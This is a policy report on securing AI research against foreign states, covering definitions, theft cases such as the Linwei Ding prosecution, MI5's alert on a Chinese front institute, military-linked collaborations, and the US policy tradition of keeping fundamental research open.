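# National strategy for securing AI research: options, institutions and trade-offs

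## What research security means, and how AI research is organised

Research security is the protection of research, and of the people doing it, from theft, covert transfer, coercion and misuse by foreign states or their agents. American officials have worried about these threats since at least the 1940s, but research security is a young policy field. Twelve countries had research security policies in 2018. By 2025, 41 countries did, with about 250 initiatives between them, according to *Why research security is back on policy agendas* (2025) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that compares its members' policies. The usual measures are rules on disclosing foreign funding, checks on foreign partners, training for researchers, and national contact points that advise universities.

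Artificial intelligence (AI) is among the fields that governments most often label sensitive, but it is hard to protect because much of the work happens in public. Researchers post their papers, share their code and sometimes give away finished models. They also often change employers and countries. In a national strategy, governments have to decide which of these activities to leave unrestricted.

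### Official definitions and neighbouring terms

No US statute defines research security. *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, uses the definition in White House guidance for NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021. That definition covers misappropriation of research that harms national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments.

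The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) defines research security more broadly. Its definition covers the undesirable transfer of critical knowledge, for instance to a foreign military; malign influence, such as pressure that leads students and researchers to censor themselves; and the use of knowledge to suppress fundamental rights. A face-recognition method that a foreign police force used against a minority would therefore fall under this definition even if it did not harm any European country's security. The definition from a G7 working group (2022) instead widens the range of perpetrators to include non-state actors and organised crime.

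Three other terms overlap with research security, and people often confuse them with it.

*Research integrity* is honest conduct in research. American agencies at first treated foreign influence as an integrity problem. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, set up a working group on "foreign influences on research integrity", and "research security" became the usual term only with NSPM-33. Integrity rules apply whether or not a foreigner is involved, but integrity and security overlap. A scientist who hides a second salary paid by a foreign university has broken a rule on honesty, and may also be hiding obligations that come with the salary.

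*Cybersecurity* is the protection of computer systems, whoever attacks them and whatever they hold. Research security includes some cybersecurity, but it also covers other risks, such as a visiting researcher taking a laboratory's work. The OECD's *Reconfiguring scientific co-operation in a changing geopolitical environment* (2025) reports that White House guidelines ask large American universities for a research security programme with four parts: cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and export control training.

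*AI safety* is the prevention of harm to the public from AI systems, whereas research security protects research from foreign states. Despite its name, Britain's AI Security Institute works largely on AI safety in this sense, studying what advanced AI can do and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. The two concerns overlap when someone steals a model, because the thief can then remove the developer's safeguards.

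### Models, weights, data and computing power

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. The weights start out random. During training, the model makes a prediction, such as the next word of a text, and the training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats an enormous number of times. The *training data* are the texts, images or recordings used as examples. *Computing power*, or compute, is the capacity of specialised chips to do this arithmetic.

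Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, puts the largest reported models at about a trillion weights. Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), in training runs that can last more than 100 days. These figures probably understate the scale of the most advanced models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose such figures for several of their largest models.

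Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without having the training data or repeating the training. Some developers publish the weights, and such models are called *open-weight*. Others keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an API, a connection that lets customers send the model questions and receive answers.

### Who pays for AI research, and who does it

Companies build most of the leading models, while universities write most of the papers. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025, using a hand-picked list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and the rest came from partnerships and other bodies. Among AI publications of 2024 whose authors' affiliations were known, universities produced 68.1% and companies 11.5%. Companies contributed only six of that year's 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022.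 Authors in the United States contributed to 46 of the 100 and authors in China to 41, so a country that closed itself off would miss much of the best published work.

AI funding is also tilted towards industry. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent US$380 billion on building AI in 2025, though that total includes things like data centres as well as research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an older but closer comparison, in which federal funding for non-defence academic AI research and Google's spending on a single laboratory, DeepMind, were each US$1.5 billion.

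This division matters for strategy because governments influence universities mainly through grants. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) describes public money as joining two systems, one in which funders set the terms of their funding and another in which researchers choose their own partners based on reputation and complementary skills. A company funded by its own revenue is outside this arrangement. American research security policies generally apply to federally funded work. The European recommendation defines research performing organisations as non-profit, though it notes that governments still need to engage companies on research security. Most of what governments call research security therefore gives them little control over the laboratories that make the leading models.

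People cross the line between the two sides all the time, mostly in one direction. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* traces the shift to Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor who sold a start-up from his laboratory to Google and moved there with two graduate students. Industry is now the first destination of new American computing PhDs, and its share has grown from about 60%, by the count of the Computing Research Association. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the likeliest to go, and that their later papers tended to be less novel and less influential. The gap can be startling. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Sanders and Schneier cite an estimate that top-cited researchers five years into a career were 100 times likelier to leave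 for industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. (That is a model's estimate, and it compares two extremes.)

Many of these people also moved from another country. In 2021, about 45% of doctorate-level workers in American science and engineering occupations were foreign-born, according to the OECD, with the highest shares among computer and mathematical scientists.

### How a result travels

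A typical result starts with a student or a small team trying an idea on a modest model. Most ideas fail at this stage. If one works, the researchers post a *preprint*, a paper that no journal or conference has yet reviewed, on a public server such as arXiv. Formal publication follows later, in a journal or at a conference. The 16 conferences that Stanford HAI tracks drew about 101,000 attendees in 2025, in person or online.

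Researchers often publish their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, which held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025. Most are personal experiments that nobody else looks at; about 207,000 had ten or more "stars", the site's mark of approval. Weights and datasets go to Hugging Face, a similar site for models, where yearly model uploads more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Other teams download this material, alter it and publish the results, and at some point a company builds the method into a product.

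Outsiders can now use many leading models but learn rather little about how developers built them. In 2025, API access was the most common form of release, covering 45 of the 95 notable models, and developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code.

The order of these steps limits what any security measure can do. Once a preprint is online, its contents can no longer be protected, so a safeguard has to apply before then or protect what the preprint leaves out.

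### What can leave a laboratory, and what copying costs

Papers, code, datasets and weights are all files. Copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. The difference between the effort of producing a file and the effort of copying it is most extreme for weights. Producing them can take months on thousands of chips, yet a trillion weights stored in a common format, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run a model of that size, a thief would still need many specialised chips, which can't be copied like files.

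Unpublished methods fall in between. Some fit on a page, such as the settings for a training run, the mixture of data, or a list of things that failed, and these are easy to copy or say aloud. The rest is judgement, such as recognising in the early hours of a run that it is going wrong. People pass this judgement on slowly, by working together.

Skilled people cannot be copied. When one changes jobs, the old employer loses the skills that the new one gains, though that person can then teach others. Skilled people and their knowledge are also hard to control by law. The OECD observes that countries have well-regulated export controls for research on chemical, biological and nuclear technologies, but find it harder to control data and know-how from research with no practical application in view.

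### Who can order, refuse or only advise

Six kinds of institution share the work, and their powers are very unequal.

| Institution | What it can order or refuse | Where it can only advise, or has no say |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Can reject an application, suspend or end a grant, and bar a researcher from future money | Work that it does not pay for |
| Licensing authority | Can refuse a licence to export listed goods, software or technical knowledge | Anything outside the legal controls |
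| Vetting office | Can refuse a person clearance for a course, post or project | People and subjects outside its scheme |
| Advice service | Nothing | Whether a partnership is wise, and how to make it safer |
| Security service | Can investigate suspected spying | Lawful collaborations, on which it briefs and warns |
| University research office | Can approve, refuse or set conditions on its own staff's agreements | Other institutions |

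Funders have the broadest practical leverage over universities. If an American agency finds that a researcher knowingly left foreign support off an application, it can also refer the case to its inspector general or to law enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service. Canada refuses grants in listed sensitive fields to teams whose members take money or in-kind support from listed military or state security institutions.

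Advice services rely on persuasion, and universities often make the final decision on lawful partnerships. Britain's Research Collaboration Advice Team helps universities reach their own decisions, and Denmark placed a similar centre inside its security service in 2023. At the Texas A&M University System, reviewers assess about 20 foreign engagements a week, including co-authorships and travel, and approve them, approve them with safeguards or reject them, according to the National Academies' *University and National Lab Responses on Research Security* (2025). Few universities are as well staffed for this work. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) summarises a report on AI research which found that awareness of the risks varies across Britain's academic sector and that researchers have little incentive to follow the official guidance.

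### Three test cases

If someone uses a professor's stolen password to copy the weights of an unreleased model from a university server, that is a cybersecurity incident whoever the thief is. It is also a research security incident if the thief works for a foreign state. If the thief is a criminal seeking a ransom, it counts as one under the G7's definition, which includes organised crime, but not under a definition limited to foreign states and their agents. In practice, the university will need weeks to identify the thief, if it ever does, so it has to respond before it can classify the incident. If a visiting researcher with a valid account copies the same file for a foreign ministry, that is also a research security incident, even though no one has broken into anything.

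If a researcher invents test scores to make a model look better, the case falls under research integrity, where the G7 text places fabrication and falsification. This holds even if the researcher is a foreign national and the paper embarrasses a national laboratory. The case would become a security matter if a foreign state had paid for or forced the false result, because the European definition counts the use of research to create disinformation as malign influence.

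**A lawful joint paper with a military university.** A European team and a foreign university that trains army officers jointly study how groups of robots coordinate. Suppose export law requires no licence, the first page lists every affiliation, and the paper is free to read, so the work involves no theft or deception. When the European Commission proposed the European rules in January 2024, it wrote that much of research security is about such "grey zones", where cooperation is legal but undesirable. The case falls within the definition of research security because the research could be misused, but that does not settle whether the team should go ahead.

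The published paper is a poor guide to whether a university should collaborate, since the foreign army could read it anyway. By taking part, the partner also gains the working code, knowledge of failed attempts, and students who learn the craft over a year of joint work. Refusing protects very little if these gains are slight, but if they are substantial and the military use is close, open publication does not justify the collaboration. Under the European recommendation, universities should weigh their own vulnerabilities, the field, the partner's country and the partner itself, then decide for themselves, so two careful universities could reach different decisions. John Sarrao of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory told the National Academies' workshop that this is acceptable where their risks differ, provided the decisions are transparent.

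## What can be taken from AI research, and how well the threat is documented

A state can obtain another country's AI research by breaking into a computer, using someone who already has access, paying for the work, or joining it openly. It can also frighten a researcher into stopping their work. Some of these acts are crimes, while others are ordinary academic collaboration with a worrying partner. The evidence therefore ranges from an eleven-day jury trial to a short public notice by a security service that does not disclose its sources.

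### Computer intrusion

Intruders often start by tricking a person into giving up a password. In March 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with doing this for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to the indictment, the group sent emails that seemed to come from a professor at another university who had admired the recipient's articles. A link led to a copy of the recipient's university login page, which recorded the password. The group got into about 8,000 professors' accounts, at 144 American universities and 176 abroad, and copied more than 31 terabytes of material. The accused stayed in Iran, so no jury has weighed the evidence.

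Much of that stolen material was academic literature that any subscriber could read. An AI laboratory could lose far more to the same method, because one account may give access to its code, training records and model weights.

### Theft by insiders

Insiders can steal research using access they already have. The fullest public record of such a theft in AI concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided notice by pasting material into the notes application on a company laptop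 and saving the notes as PDF files before uploading them.

During the same months, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023, he was setting up his own company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

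Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand. The Justice Department had argued that Ding meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding planned to give officials any secrets. The judge said Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic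 espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding was appealing as of 19 October, when the US State Department sanctioned his company, Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The department therefore did not need the link to the Chinese state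 that prosecutors had failed to prove.

According to the court's findings, the best-documented theft of AI secrets was committed for private gain. A definition of research security limited to foreign states and their agents might exclude it, but the same safeguards would have stopped it whether it was done for private gain or for a foreign state.

### Talent programmes with undisclosed duties

A talent recruitment programme, usually run by a government, pays researchers to bring their skills to a country or institution. Many countries have one, and joining is often lawful. The danger comes from contracts that give a researcher obligations to a foreign university that the home university and its funders don't know about.

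The standard example of undisclosed duties to a foreign institution is Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom a Boston jury convicted in December 2021 of tax offences and of lying to federal agencies about a Chinese programme. A contract with Wuhan University of Technology offered him up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return, he was to publish and apply for patents in the university's name. Prosecutors proved that he hid the arrangement but did not accuse him of passing on secrets, so the case does not establish that any research was lost.

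Ding also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he would help China match international levels of computing infrastructure. The jury heard this as evidence of a link to the state. Chhabria did not think the evidence as a whole was enough, which suggests that such an application is better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof of espionage.

### Money through a front organisation

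A front organisation hides who is paying for research. For example, an intelligence service gives money to an institute with a bland name, which funds a research group at a Chinese university. The group then invites a foreign colleague to contribute, and the colleague may see only the university's involvement.

On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described such an arrangement in a public espionage alert, the first it had published independently. MI5 named the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), also known in English as the China Academy of General Technology. It said the institute has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and exists mainly to fund research that improves the ministry's ability to spy. More than 100 academics linked to Britain had contributed to the institute's projects, on subjects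 including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files or objects).

Press accounts of the alert go further than MI5's wording on two points. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) reports that the academics contributed unknowingly. In the alert, as quoted in Muncaster's *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (2026), MI5 says only that "in some cases" they may not have known who was paying. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), a repost of a Guardian report, says the institute gave money to 100 or more academics, whereas MI5 counted people who had contributed to projects that the institute funded. An academic can co-write a paper funded by a Chinese colleague's grant without receiving any money. The Guardian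 also reported that some of the academics received honours, and that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence, but MI5 has not made that evidence public.

China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and said it had protested formally to the British government, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The embassy also urged British intelligence to stop undermining educational exchange and research cooperation. It had given a similar answer in June, when the security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that Chinese spies were recruiting through online job sites. An outsider cannot settle the dispute from what the two sides have published, but MI5 named an organisation and its subjects of interest,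 which universities can check against their own contracts.

Publishing the alert also had a legal effect. Section 3 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to give a foreign intelligence service material help, if the person knows this or "ought reasonably to know" it. An academic could plausibly plead ignorance before the alert, but that is now much harder, as Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out. Stan (2026), in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, reports that MI5 told anyone continuing CGTRI-funded research to take legal advice. MI5 also advised universities to review their links with the institute, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked them to end all arrangements.

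### Joint work with military-linked institutes

When an institute tied to a foreign army or police force works openly with a university in another country, knowledge passes through shared code, visits and students, as in any collaboration. This route is the easiest to count because the joint papers list both institutions.

In December 2025 Strategy Risks, an analysis firm, published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* with the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group. It presents case studies of two state-backed Chinese AI laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Fox News reports that both have direct ties to CETC, a state defence conglomerate involved in the surveillance platform used against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region. The report's main finding is that the two laboratories have co-authored roughly 3,000 papers with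 foreign researchers since 2020, including some at MIT, Stanford and Oxford.

The count covers papers with at least one author from either laboratory and at least one from abroad. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) and NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* describe the foreign authors as "overseas researchers", while Fox News calls them "Western". "Overseas" is broader and could include authors in Singapore or Japan, so the number of papers with Western authors may well be smaller than 3,000. Fox News gives the total without a method, so readers cannot tell whether it includes papers outside AI, or how a paper with one foreign author among thirty was counted.

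Even a perfect count of co-authored papers would leave the important questions open. It would give a paper on reading medical scans the same weight as one on recognising people by their walk. Co-authorship also does not show who taught whom (in some of these fields the Chinese side may well have been ahead), whether the police ever used the result, or whether the laboratory would have reached it alone. The total also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as all the papers that the two laboratories published in those years. The Human Rights Foundation adds that many papers acknowledge Western public funders, including the US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That is a fair reason for those funders to look more closely, but researchers often list every grant they hold, including ones that paid for other work.

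The study's examples are stronger evidence than the number of papers it counts. Strategy Risks says that the laboratories, with Western support, developed technology for tracking several moving objects at once, recognising people by their gait and infrared detection. All three have obvious uses in surveillance. Strategy Risks objects that Western universities treat laboratories linked to state security as ordinary partners, although Chinese law obliges all organisations to share information with the security services. It does not consider covert espionage the central problem. Its argument depends on who the partners are, and would be just as strong if there were only 300 papers.

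### Pressure on researchers

A state can also stop research it dislikes. It has leverage over a university that has staff in the country, earns money from students who come from there, or employs people with relatives there.

Sheffield Hallam University is the best-documented British case. Laura Murphy, a professor there, studied Uyghur forced labour in Western companies' supply chains. In November 2025 the BBC reported, citing internal documents, that people the university believed were Chinese state security officers had threatened its staff in China and demanded an end to the research. China had also blocked the university's websites, which made it harder to recruit Chinese students. In late 2024 the university decided not to publish a final report by Murphy's team, and in early 2025 it told her to stop the research. It apologised and lifted the ban later that year, after she began legal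 action.

Pressure from China was one of several causes. A company had sued the university for defamation over an earlier report, and the university said it could no longer get the insurance it needed. The Chinese embassy dismissed the research centre's reports on Xinjiang as fake. Still, the documents show university managers weighing the research against their business in China, a process that normally leaves no record.

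The research was not about AI, but work on face recognition in Xinjiang could provoke the same response. Nobody knows how often such work does. Strategy Risks found that only two of the Western AI ethics organisations it examined had publicly condemned China's use of AI for repression between 2020 and 2025. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation partly blames financial ties. Silence is weak evidence of pressure, though, because an institute that was never interested in the subject would also be silent.

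### What a rival gains: the counterfactual test

Access to research matters only to the extent that it lets a rival do more than it could have done anyway with published papers, services on sale and its own effort. This comparison is called the counterfactual test. Often the gain is time, because a capable rival would have got there eventually.

**An open paper on coordinating drone swarms.** Once the paper is online, there is nothing left to take from the text itself. As in the earlier case of the military university, a co-author may gain more than the text, depending on how close the research is to a working swarm. If the researchers tested their method only in simulation, most of the remaining work lies in radios, batteries and resistance to jamming, about which they may know very little. If they flew fifty drones outdoors and kept the flight data, the co-author gains a good deal.

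The test assumes that the paper would exist anyway, which may not be true when a funder chooses the question. The funder gets research that might otherwise never have happened, and benefits from it even if the researchers publish all of it. Part of MI5's complaint about CGTRI is that foreign experts were helping an intelligence service solve its technical problems in this way. For funding and joint projects, the right comparison is therefore with what would happen without the project.

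Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a third less computing power and keeps it secret. Anyone who steals the method gains the entire saving at first. The advantage shrinks as employees change jobs and other teams discover the same method, so protecting it preserves the advantage for months or perhaps years. The method is most useful to a rival that has skilled engineers but too few chips, and may be useless to a rival without such engineers.

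Ding's case shows the same gap between having a secret and using it, although his documents described hardware and software rather than a training method. His lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The potential gain was large, since the files covered much of what makes Google's data centres hard to copy, but there is no public evidence that any Chinese laboratory benefited from them.

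**A set of model weights.** The value of a theft depends on what a rival could get without it. A stolen copy of an open-weight model is worth no more than a free download. A stolen closed model can be worth far more, because the thief skips the whole training run. How much more is harder to work out, because a rival can already download the best open-weight model and can often pay to send questions to the closed one. It can then *distil* the closed model, which means training its own model on the answers. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes. The more a rival can extract this way, the less a theft adds. A theft therefore adds most when the developer has not yet released the model to anyone, and the loss fades as better models come out.

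By this test, the weights of unreleased models are the highest priority for protection, followed closely by unpublished methods. Published papers are the lowest priority, although the projects that produce them may still be worth checking.

### Why public evidence is thin

One reason is that a security service might lose its source if it explained how it knew about CGTRI's funding, so it publishes a conclusion and asks the public to trust it. Prosecutors, by contrast, have to prove their case in open court, and the Ding ruling shows how hard it is to prove a foreign government's involvement, even with thousands of pages of stolen documents.

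Embarrassment also discourages disclosure. A university that admits to a loss risks its reputation, its grants and its overseas recruitment. Sheffield Hallam's dealings came to light only because Murphy used data protection law to obtain the university's internal records. Companies have similar motives. An intruder copied details from OpenAI's internal message forum in early 2023, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* more than a year later. OpenAI's executives had believed that the intruder was a private individual, and had not told the FBI. The Australian National University is an exception. In 2019 it published a step-by-step account of an intrusion into its network, without naming a culprit.

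Britain has no national database of international research collaborations. Even with one, according to Wonkhe, it would be very hard to trace who ultimately funds a foreign partner.

Much of the public evidence comes from organisations with a stake in how serious the threat appears, and much of it consists of large totals. In 2023 MI5's director-general, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, according to City A.M.'s *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. Most of those approaches may have failed. *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025), published by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such risks, cites $560 million in gifts and contracts that Harvard reportedly accepted from mainland China and Hong Kong between 2010 and 2025. That total alone does not show what the money paid for.

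The known cases are also a skewed sample, because investigators catch careless thieves more easily than careful ones and find more where they look harder. Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The public record is therefore good evidence that the routes exist, but it cannot support an estimate of how much AI research foreign states take.

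Governments have to act without courtroom proof, because waiting for it would mean acting after the loss. It is sensible to require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. Logging who copies weights from a server imposes little burden and works against criminals as well as spies, so it needs no estimate of how common state theft is. Advice to review links with one named institute can reasonably rest on intelligence that the public never sees. A ban on a whole nationality or field needs much stronger evidence, because it would certainly harm many innocent people and its benefit is a guess. McCallum said in a 2022 address published by MI5 that the presence of almost 150,000 Chinese students at British universities was, in almost all cases, good for both sides.

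Governments could also improve the evidence by letting universities report incidents in confidence, with the totals published by route, and by requiring a record of who ultimately funds foreign collaborations. Both measures would take up university staff time. Without them, ministers will still be relying on the same few cases in ten years.

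## Fundamental research and the argument for openness

A government that cannot tell how much research it is losing will handle most cases by its default rule. Since 1985, the US default has been to leave the results of federally funded university science unrestricted if the work is what American policy calls *fundamental research*.

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The directive contrasts it with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production. The word "fundamental" is misleading, because the definition includes applied work and depends on whether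 researchers normally share their results. It covers a university team's published method for recognising vehicles from the air, but not an abstract theorem about learning that a company proves and keeps secret.

### From the Cold War dispute to Directive 189

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in *Physics Today*, traces the dispute to the Bucy report of 1976, in which a Pentagon advisory panel urged the government to control technical know-how more tightly than finished products. Universities teach know-how, so officials began to look at them. In August 1982, researchers withdrew about 100 unclassified papers from an engineering conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

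That year a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied how much the Soviet Union was gaining. It found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviets, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The panel would still have accepted mild limits on unclassified university work in a grey area, where a technology met all four of these conditions: it moved quickly from basic science to use, it had direct military applications or concerned production methods, it would soon give the Soviets a significant military benefit, and no country with looser controls could supply it.

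President Reagan's directive, signed on 21 September 1985, left out this middle ground. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control, the government should classify the information, which means marking it as secret and limiting access to people with a clearance and a need to know. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before it awards the grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. If it does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Because classification is formal and expensive, officials must justify secrecy under this rule.

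Scientists mostly welcomed the directive, although *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive's text and cover memorandum. The directive also covers only federally funded research, so it does not protect company-funded work. Later administrations kept it. Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it for the Bush White House in 2001, and Ashton Carter did so for the Defense Department in 2010.

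### How export law treats fundamental research

Export control is statutory, so it falls within the directive's exception. It can apply inside a university, because showing controlled technical knowledge to a foreign doctoral student counts as an export. The regulations therefore contain their own exemption, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes such technology or software from the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that the work qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. The exemption does not require federal funding or a university affiliation, so a company laboratory that intends to publish can also use it.

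Researchers can lose the exemption by what they agree to.

| What the researchers accept | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| A temporary delay while a sponsor protects its patent rights | None |
| A sponsor's check that the paper does not reveal confidential information it supplied | None |
| A sponsor's right to block publication | Lost until that right ends |
| Limits on the citizenship of team members | Lost while the limits apply |
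| A decision to keep some code or technical results secret | Lost for the material they keep back |

The citizenship limit appears in guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. The export rules for military technology have a separate exemption. According to Oklahoma State University, a university loses that exemption if it accepts other restrictions on publication, or takes government money that comes with specific controls on access to the results.

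The exemption also covers only the information that research produces. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* notes that controlled information a team receives to do the work stays controlled. So does physical equipment. A team that loses the exemption becomes subject to the licensing rules but may not need a licence, because many technologies need none for most destinations.

Under these rules, a cautious team that publishes its paper on a worrying model but withholds the weights may bring those weights under export law. Oddly, the team would keep the exemption if it released the model in full.

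### Who makes the case for openness

In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American basic science, asked JASON whether some areas of fundamental research needed tighter control. JASON is a group of professors that usually advises the government on classified matters. Its report, *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), concludes that controls beyond Directive 189 are neither feasible nor desirable. AI is one of its main examples. Researchers use AI in biology, chemistry, physics, engineering and social science, so nobody can separate the field from the rest of science and restrict it.

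JASON also rejected an intermediate label, "controlled unclassified information", which the government uses for sensitive material that is not secret. The label already had 125 categories, including one for pesticide producer surveys. To protect a field of research this way, officials would have to treat all its results as "born controlled" until a reviewer released them.

JASON took the threat seriously. After seeing classified evidence, it reported hidden commitments, a lack of reciprocity and poor transparency, which it linked to actions by the Chinese government and its institutions. In a passage quoted by FAS, a science policy organisation, it also found that some supposed theft by foreign researchers looked more like ordinary sharing among colleagues. Its main recommendation was that scientists declare all their foreign positions and support, and that universities and funders treat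 a failure to do so as seriously as faked data. It also advised asking who is paying for a foreign project and who will control publication before joining it.

JASON returned to the subject in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), which advised NSF to assess risk project by project and warned that researchers' awareness of security was too low, according to Research Professional News (*National Science Foundation told it should assess research risks on project-by-project basis*).

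Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming the Future*, restated the case on behalf of the Computing Research Association. They asked Congress to pass a resolution reaffirming Directive 189 and opposed any new "sensitive but not classified" label. They also wanted uniform rules that do not punish researchers for collaborations that were legal, and even encouraged, a few years earlier. On openness, the paper relies on JASON's conclusion rather than new data, and both JASON and the association consist largely of people who would be subject to any restrictions. Their argument therefore has to be judged on its four premises.

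### Open work is checked and improved faster

When a team posts its code, people outside the team find the mistakes and build on what works. Aiken and colleagues argue that limits on how scientists interact inevitably slow this process.

The leading AI companies disclose less about their models than they used to, and their progress has not slowed. This shows that a few closed laboratories can thrive while other researchers publish openly, but not that they would do as well if the rest of the literature closed too. A company with thousands of engineers can check its work internally, which a university group of six cannot, and it can also read everything that universities publish. Aiken and colleagues trace the current American position in AI to research investments of the 1980s and 1990s.

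### A leading country draws in more than it gives away

Openness mainly draws in people. JASON reports that between 1995 and 2015, the number of foreign full-time graduate students in computer science at American universities rose from 7,883 to 45,970, while the number of American students rose from 8,627 to 12,539. About 70% of foreign graduates in computer science and mathematics stayed in the United States for ten years or more. In the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), SLAC's John Sarrao argued that without international engagement the United States would have nothing worth stealing.

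This premise fits a country that is well ahead, but the United States is no longer well ahead in AI research. Authors in China now contribute to almost as many of the most-cited papers as authors in the United States. In 2019, JASON already saw signs that higher Chinese salaries and stricter American visa rules were keeping Chinese scientists at home.

But near-parity also strengthens the case for exchange, because a country has more to learn from equals than from followers. Although a country that published nothing could still read foreign papers, it would struggle to recruit foreign students or join foreign projects, which provide the practical skill that papers leave out.

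### Restrictions cost more than the losses they prevent

Nobody has established this in general. The Corson panel's finding about the Soviet Union is more than forty years old, and the National Academies roundtable concluded that the present threat is different in kind because adversaries have greater resources. JASON itself called the scale of the problem "poorly defined". Scientists notice the harm from a refused visa immediately, whereas a theft may stay hidden for years, so they are likely to give too much weight to the harms of restriction.

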